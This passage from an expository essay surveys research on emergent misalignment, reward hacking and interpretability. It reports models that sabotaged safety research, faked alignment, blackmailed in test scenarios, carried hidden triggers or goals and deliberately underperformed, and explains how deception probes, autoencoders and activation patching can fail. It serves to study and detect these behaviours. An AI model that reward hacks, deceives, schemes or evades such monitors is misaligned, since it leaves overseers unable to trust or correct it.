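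But the teaching requests also put words about classes and legitimate purposes into the training data, and a model could learn to be misaligned only when such words appear in the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the teaching data. As before, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they added text saying that the user was preparing materials for a class and had a legitimate purpose, 7.1 per cent of answers were misaligned on average over seven training runs. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with and without the added text, so the text alone doesn't explain the result. With the added text, the rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3 per cent. For GPT-4.1, then, the teaching requests partly confined the misalignment to prompts that resembled the training data, rather than fully preventing it.

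Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues used minimal pairs. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest ordinary dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to "How do I make a quick buck?", but 4.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the question ended with "in the maritime industry". It also gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but changing the road trip to a fishing trip raised the rate to 8.7 per cent. In Dretske's terms, the mention of fishing is a triggering cause, and the poisoned recipes are a structuring cause because they gave the mention of fishing this effect. An evaluator who didn't know about the recipes would have had little reason to ask about fishing.

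Misalignment rates of a few per cent are hard to interpret. In a position paper on research into human-like misalignment, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored one set of answers with different judge models and cut-offs, and got misalignment rates from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but odd data. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. The rate was 4.5 per cent after training on toilet humour and similar material. So harmful examples aren't necessary for a small effect, and a low rate by itself doesn't show that a model learned bad intentions. The 7.1 per cent rate for GPT-4.1 is more convincing because the same judges scored the secure-code models near zero.

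Researchers also disagree about what the training changes in the model. A popular explanation is that language models learn to imitate malicious characters, or personas, from their pretraining text, and that fine-tuning on bad behaviour makes such a persona more active. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a small set of persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 to 0.0 per cent. This supports the explanation, as it is evidence that the directions are a mediator, meaning that the fine-tuning data causes misaligned answers through them.

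Other findings complicate the explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced persona features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. The content alone is therefore not sufficient, and the form of the training examples also matters. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) compared six kinds of harmful training data in one model. The model described itself as harmful after training on some kinds, but after training on others it behaved just as harmfully and described itself as an aligned AI system. A single malicious persona doesn't easily explain both patterns.

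### Reward hacking and tests that fail to generalise

Companies don't normally train their models on deliberately insecure code, but they do use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earns a high score. A model may learn to reward hack, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by making a program exit before its tests can fail. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of models that learned to do this in the company's coding environments. The models also became misaligned in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research and pretending to be aligned.

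MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave such models ordinary safety training, which used chat-like prompts and rewarded answers that people would prefer. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of the earlier misalignment remained on agentic tasks, where a model carries out work with tools. A model that had misbehaved on 20 per cent of agentic tasks, for instance, might still misbehave on 14 per cent.

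The chat tests were accurate for chats, but a clean result on them should not be taken as evidence about the model's behaviour in general. Before the safety training, misalignment in chats went together with misalignment on agentic tasks, so a chat test could have served as a rough indicator of both. The training removed the misalignment in chats but left much of it on agentic tasks, so a clean chat result no longer indicated that the model was aligned on both. This is likely to happen whenever developers train a model on prompts that resemble the test, because the training improves the score directly and makes it a weaker indicator of other behaviour.

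Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated the link between reward hacking and misalignment in an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and included hints about how to cheat. They then measured misalignment in conversations and in two scenarios, one of which gave the model a chance to blackmail someone to stop the deployment of a monitoring system. Misalignment rose as models learned to cheat, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

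That comparison is observational. The experimenters didn't choose which runs would learn to cheat, so the cheating and the misalignment could have a common cause. Jose and Stastny therefore also trained models on a version of the problems with the loopholes closed. These models ended up less misaligned, which is better evidence that the opportunity to cheat increased misalignment.

A further condition kept the loopholes but told the model during training that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. This method, inoculation prompting, resembles the teaching control for insecure code. The models still learned to cheat, but they were about as aligned as models that had not. Cheating is therefore not sufficient for broader misalignment, and how training presents the cheating seems to matter. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found that inoculation reduced misalignment by 75 to 90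 per cent. However, Jose and Stastny note that a replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation, and some other models have learned to reward hack often without becoming broadly misaligned.

Inoculation can also leave a model with a trigger for the unwanted behavior. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that would normally lead it to identify as Hitler when a prompt used a particular format, and added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. The trained models nearly always claimed to be Hitler when given this instruction and almost never did without it. Many also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters, so they seem to have responded more to the instruction's words than to its meaning.

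In a related experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions. Under the inoculation prompt, 18.4 per cent of its answers to other questions were misaligned. The rate fell to 3.1 per cent when the training examples came from a model that reasoned before answering, and the examples included that reasoning. When Dubiński and colleagues removed the reasoning but kept the answers that followed it, the rate was 6.3 per cent, so most of the improvement must have come from something else about those examples.

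Before reinforcement learning began, Jose and Stastny also tried to change a model's view of reward hacking by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates and approved of its own attempts to cheat. When it learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its approval therefore did not work like an inoculation prompt, which should have kept it aligned. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents ($p = 0.008$). The documents alone had raised misalignment in the blackmail scenario, but the difference remained when Jose and Stastny left that scenario out ($p = 0.016$). They suspect that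 the documents strengthened the model's association between reward hacking and misalignment, even though its answers suggested the opposite.

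## Evidence from reading activations

A model's statements about its own conduct can be unreliable evidence of how it behaves, as with the model that approved of reward hacking. Researchers therefore also record a model's activations while it works, without intervening, and look for patterns correlated with deception, harm or recognizing that it is being tested.

### Training and scoring a probe

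Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes to detect deception in the open model Gemma 2 9B. Each pair of training examples used the same factual statement as the model's reply, but different system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). One prompt told the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other a deceptive one. The researchers recorded the activations at one layer for each token of the reply. They left out the last five tokens, so that the probe couldn't learn from whether the statement turned out to be true, and averaged the rest into a single list $x$.

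Logistic regression then chose weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

was close to 1 for the deceptive prompts and close to 0 for the honest ones. The weights form a direction, and $p$ rises with the value along it.

Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a random deceptive example gets a higher reading than a random honest one. Suppose three deceptive replies get readings of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The deceptive reply has the higher reading in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

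When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested probes on separate parts of the same dataset, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of ten deception datasets. The standard probe, trained on the honest and deceptive personas, averaged only 0.689 across the ten. On one dataset, where prompts pressured the model to misstate facts it knew, the standard probe scored 0.374, meaning it usually gave honest replies higher readings than the lies. Something in the activations separated lies from honest replies in nearly every dataset, but the standard probe evidently hadn't always learned to detect it.

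The system prompts used to train the probes explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in their performance, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5 per cent. A probe trained with a prompt about lying under pressure scored 0.697 on the difficult dataset. That score is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose this probe after testing all of them on the same data.

### What the probe may have learned by itself

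A probe tests whether a property can be decoded from a model's activations, which may be possible even if the model never computes that property. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a sufficiently flexible probe can recover any property computable from the input. For instance, if the activations preserve the digits in an addition problem, such a probe could learn to add them even if the model never does.

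John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes. The researcher gives the inputs random labels, trains a second probe to predict these, and calculates

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) shows how much difference the subtraction can make. A probe on a Llama model had the right colour of an object among its ten best guesses 82.4 per cent of the time. The control probe did so 88.2 per cent of the time, so the first result was no evidence that the activations represented colour. There were only about eight colours, and a probe could do well by always listing them. For the capitals of countries, the real probe was right only 40 per cent of the time, but this was better evidence that the activations represented the answer, because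 the control probe was right only 13 per cent of the time.

Another control shuffles the labels during training and keeps the real ones for the test. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for parity (whether a count is odd or even) were at least 99.97 per cent accurate, while probes trained on shuffled labels were between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent accurate. This shows that the activations correlate with the real labels, but not why. If every harmful prompt in a dataset is blunt, a probe that detects bluntness will pass this control, because shuffling also breaks the link between bluntness and the labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore adds a classifier that uses only the text. If that classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's result is no evidence that the model has computed anything beyond the wording.

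A failed probe is also weak evidence, because it shows only that this kind of probe couldn't find the property at the layer and position tested.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders rest on the assumption that a model represents many more features than there are numbers in its list of activations, with only a few features active at once. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard design. An encoder turns the activations $x$ into a long list $z$, most of whose entries are zero, and a decoder uses $z$ to rebuild $x$ from learned directions $d_j$:

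$$z = f(W x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j + b'$$

Here $W$, $b$ and $b'$ are learned and $f$ sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many directions, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Neither term measures what a direction means or how it affects the model's output.

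An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features, because the same list of numbers can have several short descriptions. For example, $(3, 3)$ is 3 times $(1, 0)$ plus 3 times $(0, 1)$, but it is also 3 times $(1, 1)$. Korznikov and colleagues tested how much this matters by generating artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, which allows a fixed number of active directions, recovered 43 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent when all features were equally common.

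Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so to test autoencoders on one, the researchers compared ordinary ones with versions whose directions or encoders were wholly or partly random. The partly random versions scored close to the ordinary autoencoders on how easily a language model could label their features (0.87 against 0.90), probing with single features (0.69 against 0.72) and making targeted edits (0.73 against 0.72).

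The partly random directions could still learn something, however. One version required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a real feature perpendicular to that starting point. The results therefore show that directions can score well on these tests while remaining mostly random, but not that training is useless.

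Chance also affects which features ordinary autoencoders learn. For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features each, only 30 per cent were shared across different starts. They conclude that the features are a useful way to break down the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

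### Testing automatic labels

An autoencoder produces far too many features for people to label by hand. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which one language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a short label. Another model then uses the label to make predictions about new texts. In simulation scoring, it predicts how active the feature is on each token. In detection scoring, it picks out the texts that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the highlighted tokens in a text are the ones that activate the feature.

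These scores depend on the labels. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a scoring model had a detection accuracy of 0.803 with the correct labels and 0.504, about chance, with shuffled ones. But *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) calls the usual scores correlational and adds a test of whether a label predicts the effect of intervening on the feature. Scores on that test had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features that were harder to describe by their inputs tended to be slightly easier to describe by their effects. A feature whose label scores well on its inputs may therefore be a poor guide to what the model will do.

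### Comparing trained networks with random ones

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) supported the method by showing that learned features got better label scores than features from simpler baselines. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made a harder comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers, which left the models unable to predict text, and trained autoencoders on the activations. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the label and reconstruction scores were similar to those for the trained models.

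The likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about its input. The same word produces similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on that word, and a language model can label it accurately. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random embedding, label scores fell to near chance. Average label scores do not reflect one difference between trained and random models. In later layers, the trained models' features were active on a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract content, while the random models' features were still active on only one or a few.

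*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for probes, methods that highlight important inputs, and some causal methods. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in the brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for chance matches.

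The paper's proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher should state which questions about the network the explanation is meant to answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure error. The error of an explanation $e$ is then

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[ D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q) \right]$$

where $q$ is a question and $D$ measures how far apart the answers are. For a probe, the questions all take the form "what is the label, given these activations?" A low error on them leaves open what would happen if someone changed the activations.

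The researcher should also report uncertainty and test the result against alternatives, such as networks with random weights. With $B$ random networks, the $p$-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, $p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 12 match it, $p$ is 13/101, or about 0.13.

In one demonstration, probes on BERT, an older language model, predicted whether film reviews were positive far better than guessing. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. In another demonstration, a probe on just the embeddings of place names in a small Pythia model accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the end, while the trained layers increased it slightly.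 The difference between trained and random layers was clear by the final layers.

This comparison separates what training added to the layers from what was already in the input or the embeddings, but it doesn't show which information the model uses. BERT could rely on the sentiment of single words even though a random network preserves the same information, and Pythia could arrange place names by location without using the arrangement to answer a question.

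### Comparing readings with interventions

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, checked which of the features behind a probe affect a model's answers. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements and told it to answer deceptively, replying "True" or "False". An existing truth probe separated the true statements from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers then ranked 16,384 sparse autoencoder features in two ways, by how closely each one aligned with the probe's direction and by how strongly a tiny change in it would shift the balance between "True" and "False". The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

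They then subtracted sets of features from the activations. Removing features from the top of both rankings flipped 13 per cent of answers with 16 features and 27 per cent with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. The gap was smaller when the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other half, at 12.2 per cent for shared features and 8.5 for probe-only ones. Another comparison used sets of 16 features:

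| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to reproduce the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest in the ranking by effect on the answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The paper's title suggests a sharper division than these results support. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1 per cent of answers, so what this probe reads affects the model's output. The set that flipped the most answers in the table was also chosen with the probe, but the selection accounted for how active each feature was. Alignment alone was a poor guide to which features mattered, because a feature with activity $f$ and direction $d$ contributes $f\,(w \cdot d)$ to the reading. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activity of 0.1 contributes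 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activity of 2 contributes 0.6.

The shared features seem to push the model towards saying "True", whether or not that is honest, so it would also be wrong to call them "deception features". In a run with 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the share of correct answers fell from 40 to 33 per cent.

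Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a wider gap between what can be read from a model's activations and what controls its behavior. They studied the realization effect, in which people take more risks after a loss on paper than after one they have settled. They used 756 pairs of prompts to compute a direction in Gemma 3 4B that separated settled outcomes from open ones, and it also did so on new prompts. An increase of one standard deviation along this direction predicted a bet 84 Swiss francs larger, but the difference fell to 5 francs, which was not statistically significant, after they controlled for the subject, the amounts and other aspects of the prompt. The structure of the prompts was apparently a common cause of the reading and the bet.

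The steering results agreed with the adjusted figure. The median change in the bet was zero at every steering strength, and the average bet rose slightly whether the researchers steered towards "settled" or towards "open". This is good evidence that a direction can be readable without giving control over behaviour, but weaker evidence that the model ignores whether an outcome is settled. Steering had only a small effect even when the task was to label outcomes as settled or open, so the direction may have been a poor way to change the representation. The model also didn't reproduce the human realization effect without steering, so there was little for steering to change.

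An intervention can also change behaviour where a probe detects almost nothing. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B reasons to deceive without telling it to. At the last token of the prompt, a probe predicted whether the reply would be deceptive with only 53 per cent accuracy, where chance was 50. Yet subtracting a direction computed at that position turned 86 per cent of fabricated replies honest, compared with an average of 35 per cent for random directions. There were few fabricated replies, but the difference is large.

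A thermostat that nobody adjusts would show a similar pattern. Its setting never changes, so it can't predict which days are warmer indoors, but turning the thermostat would change the temperature. Probes depend on the variation that ordinary prompts produce, whereas an intervention creates its own.

### Deception probes on new kinds of falsehood

Testing a probe on new kinds of text can show which description of what it detects is correct. Gupta and colleagues took two deception probes that other researchers had trained on Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on replies that were not meant to deceive. The probes wrongly flagged 87 to 100 per cent of replies when the model was sarcastic, played a game of "wrong answers only", or recited a line as an actor. They flagged fewer than 36 per cent when it played an alien, or paraphrased or translated someone else's lie. When the model played a medieval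 peasant with mistaken beliefs, the probe trained on role-play flagged 96 per cent of replies and the other flagged only 4 per cent.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes detect role-play, false content or deception as a topic, rather than an intention to deceive. The results fit some of these descriptions better than others. Deception as a topic fits badly because the paraphrased and translated lies were on that topic too. Role-play fits badly because the alien was also role-play, though in the published example it correctly names Russia as the largest country. Stating something false in one's own turn fits most of the results, but not those for the peasant, on whom the two probes disagreed. The probes probably learned different things, although their training data had the same labels.

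In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false, regardless of intent. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, and nearly all the falsehoods contradict something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact. The researchers often added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and used the difference between the probe's readings for the answers "Yes" and "No". If sarcasm or role-play raises both readings equally, subtracting one from the other removes that effect. This may make the probes more robust than the earlier ones, though the two studies used different models and tests.

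The probes carried over well to falsehoods that nobody could identify from the transcript. On political questions that Chinese models tend to answer with official positions, the AUROC was at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes on eight models that had learned through fine-tuning to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They compared these lies with honest denials of goals the models didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, just over 0.8 for two, and 0.63 for the last, which was supposed to do badly at maths on purpose.

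In one test, two models denied having the same goal in the same words, but only one of them was lying. A probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. No feature of the wording can explain this, so successful transfer of this kind rules out many of the confounds that often affect deception probes and makes it much more likely that the probe detects something about the model's own state.

But that state may not cause the model to lie. Training could have produced the denial and, separately, the state that the probe detects, just as a drop in air pressure causes both a storm and a low barometer reading. To find out, researchers would have to change the state and see whether the model still lies.

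A simpler baseline comes closer to showing an effect on output. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". Across the eight models, the median AUROC was 0.913 for this self-report and 0.908 for the probe. The "Yes" and "No" probabilities are part of the model's output, so whatever separates its lies from its honest denials must affect at least that answer, though it may not be what the probe detects.

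One of the eight models promoted a fictional cloud company to business customers but was trained to behave normally with users on the free tier. The probe caught 94 per cent of the model's lies when it denied this goal to business customers, but flagged only 2 per cent of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in its free-tier role, may not "believe" that it has the goal, in which case these denials weren't lies and the probe was right. The low readings are also consistent with the model holding the belief in both roles and the probe missing nearly all of its lies to free users.

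## Evidence from patching and ablating activations

Researchers can test whether a state that a probe detects also affects what a model writes by ablating or patching the activations that carry that state. Patching is usually more informative, because the researcher can control which information changes by choosing two prompts that differ in one respect.

### A patching experiment step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, discuss a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher who wants to know which component supplies the landmark's location can compare this clean prompt with a corrupted one, "The Louvre is in". The experiment has four steps:

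1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, where it answers "Paris".
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Paris" towards "Rome".

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris". Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The share of the clean behaviour that the patch restored is

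$$\frac{2.5 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = \frac{4.5}{6} = 0.75$$

Other measures give a different share for the same patch. If "Rome" and "Paris" are the only likely answers, the probability of "Rome" is 98 per cent in the clean run, 12 per cent in the corrupted run and 92 per cent in the patched run, so the restored share is 0.93. If the researcher only records which city the model ranks first, the share is 1. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, because components add to the scores directly. A component that adds 2 to a score might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components add.

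The logit difference can also make a patch that damages the model look like a partial restoration. If a patch disrupts the model so badly that it scores the two cities equally, the difference is 0 and the restored share is 2/6, or 0.33, although the patch has restored nothing about the Colosseum. The researcher can detect this by checking whether the score for "Rome" rose or only the score for "Paris" fell.

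The choice of corrupted prompt determines which components the experiment can locate. Comparing the English prompt with "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate components that track the language, and comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" would locate components that select which fact to recall. A component that makes the model expect a place name probably has nearly the same activation on the Colosseum and Louvre prompts, so patching it would change almost nothing, even if the model couldn't answer without it.

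### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, putting a corrupted value into the clean run to see whether the answer changes. This is called noising, while putting a clean value into the corrupted run is called denoising. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, presents noising as a test of which components are necessary and denoising as a test of which are sufficient. The two tests can give opposite results for the same component.

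Suppose components A and B both feed into C, and the model answers correctly only if C is active. A and B are both active on the clean prompt and both inactive on the corrupted one. If C is an AND gate, it needs both inputs, and if it is an OR gate, either is enough. Patching A alone gives these results:

| Gate | Clean A in the corrupted run | Corrupted A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | No effect, because B is still inactive | The answer breaks |
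| OR | The answer returns | No effect, because B is still active |

A is a cause of the answer in both gates, but a researcher who used only denoising would miss it in the AND gate, and one who used only noising would miss it in the OR gate. "Necessary" and "sufficient" here are relative to the rest of the run, which is clean in noising and corrupted in denoising.

Both tests can miss a cause. Suppose the model answers correctly if A and B are both active, or if D and E are both active. A is then an INUS condition in Mackie's sense, neither necessary nor sufficient by itself. Putting clean A into the corrupted run doesn't change the answer because B is inactive, and putting corrupted A into the clean run doesn't change it because D and E still produce the correct answer. The researcher could reveal A's role by keeping D corrupted while changing A, but would have to know to try that combination.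 A model with 144 attention heads has $2^{144}$ sets of heads, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$, which is too many to test.

A successful denoising experiment is also easy to overinterpret when the component comes late in the model. In Heimersheim and Nanda's invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". If the corrupted prompt is two random words, restoring the neuron brings back the answer, but restoring the head doesn't, because the neuron also depends on "Peace". Restoring the neuron works because its clean activation already reflects what the head copied, so the result doesn't show that the neuron acts alone. Noising finds both components, because corrupting either one stops the model from producing "Prize".

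### Total, direct and indirect effects

The same experiments can be described as mediation analysis, which studies how a cause has its effect through intermediate variables. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applies Pearl's definitions to gender bias. In its example, a model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1 per cent of the time and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the probabilities to 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, a ratio of 13.1. The analysis measures how much of this change passes through a particular neuron or attention head.

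Let $x_0$ be the original prompt and $x_1$ the changed one. Let $M(x)$ be the value a component takes on prompt $x$, and $Y(x, m)$ the output measure when the model receives prompt $x$ with the component fixed at $m$. Then

$$\text{total effect} = Y(x_1, M(x_1)) - Y(x_0, M(x_0))$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(x_1, M(x_0)) - Y(x_0, M(x_0))$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = Y(x_0, M(x_1)) - Y(x_0, M(x_0))$$

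The direct effect is the change in $Y$ when the prompt changes but the component keeps its old value, and the indirect effect is the change in $Y$ when the component changes but the prompt stays the same. Vig and colleagues divide each effect by the starting value $Y(x_0, M(x_0))$, so the total effect in the nurse example is about 92.6.

If $x_0$ is the corrupted prompt and $x_1$ the clean one, denoising measures the indirect effect. In the Colosseum example, the total effect is 6 and the indirect effect through the patched component is 4.5. Noising measures the total effect minus the direct effect, which equals the indirect effect only if the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. In the AND and OR gates they don't. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the total effect is 1 in both gates. The direct effect and the indirect effect through A are both 0 in the AND gate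 and both 1 in the OR gate.

Vig and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects in GPT-2 roughly added up to the total, which surprised them because the model is not linear. They then looked for the heads that carry the effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which "she" or "he" could refer to a nurse or a farmer. Intervening on 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them, and the first six heads their search selected were in layers 4 and 5. A network with random weights showed much smaller total effects, so the bias comes from training.

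Many heads reduced the effect, so a few heads that strongly increase it can match the total while the contributions of the other 134 roughly cancel. The match therefore doesn't show that those 134 heads do nothing.

Ordinary patching also doesn't show which route an effect takes, because every later component can respond when a researcher patches a head. Path patching gives the new value only to a chosen later component, or only to the final scores, while everything else still receives the old value. It can show whether one head affects the answer directly or only by changing what another head does.

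### The indirect-object circuit and its backups

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name on 99.3 per cent of such sentences, and the average logit difference was 3.56. The researchers looked for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that is responsible for a behaviour.

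The researchers worked backwards from the output. First they replaced each head's direct contribution to the final scores with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names. Three late heads, which they called name movers, mattered most. These heads attended to "Mary" and copied that name to the output. Next the researchers patched the paths into the name movers and found four heads that keep them from attending to "John". Those four depend on earlier heads that detect that "John" has occurred twice. The full circuit has 26 heads. It finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other.

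To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of every head outside it with averages over sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. Researchers call this property faithfulness.

But when the researchers ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads had taken over. They picked out the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers, although only four had closely resembled name movers before the ablation. They suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so trains it to work without them.

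The backups resemble the standby generator that keeps a lamp lit when the mains fails. Someone who judged the name movers by the 5 per cent drop would wrongly conclude that they hardly matter, when they normally supply most of the answer. Path patching avoids this error because it measures a head's direct contribution while the other heads keep their usual values. Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that backups are often imperfect. In one study, the backups replaced about 70 per cent of the ablated component's contribution, which left a visible effect of 30 per cent.

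Redundancy also means that a faithful circuit can leave out important parts. If two identical routes lead to an answer, either one reproduces the model's behaviour by itself. Wang and colleagues therefore tested completeness by removing the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the whole model $M$ and comparing the resulting logit differences $F$:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

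A complete circuit should give a small value for every choice of $K$. The values were small when the researchers removed heads at random or all heads of one type. But a search for the worst case found sets with a value of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference, so the circuit is missing something that the model can use.

A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right name's logit, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the full circuit came within 0.46. Leaving out heads that lower the logit difference can bring a circuit's score closer to the model's, even though the circuit is then a less accurate account of how the model works.

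Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to look for inputs that would make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of the story, and the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the share was 0.4 per cent, so the added length wasn't the cause. This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition, but weaker evidence about the particular heads, since any account based on repetition would predict the same failure. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

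Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used noising and denoising together to search for connections in GPT-2 small. They classified a connection as part of an AND gate if only noising found it, as part of an OR gate if only denoising did, and as a separate additive contribution if both did. When they removed connections to check these classifications, removing one connection in an AND gate changed the output about as much as removing two, while removing one in an OR gate changed it little. The OR gates in the names circuit almost always joined heads with the same function, as expected if the heads back each other up, while the AND gates usually joined heads with different functions.

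The combined search also gave more consistent results. Chen and colleagues ran each method 30 times with different random seeds, looking for circuits of a fixed size. For circuits of 1,000 connections in the names task, two circuits from one noising-only method differed, on average, in about 90 more connections than two from the combined search. Yet the circuits from both methods were about equally faithful, so reproducing the model's answers did not show that a search had found all the routes to them.

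These experiments show that researchers can trace a narrow behaviour in some detail in a model with 117 million weights. They don't show how often this would work in larger models or for more complex behaviours. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, about three times the size, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affected the answer, but some of these heads attended to neither name.

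### What a positive result establishes

Suppose a researcher changes an activation from its usual value $a$ to $\tilde{a}$ and finds that a measure $m$ changes on average over a set of prompts $P$:

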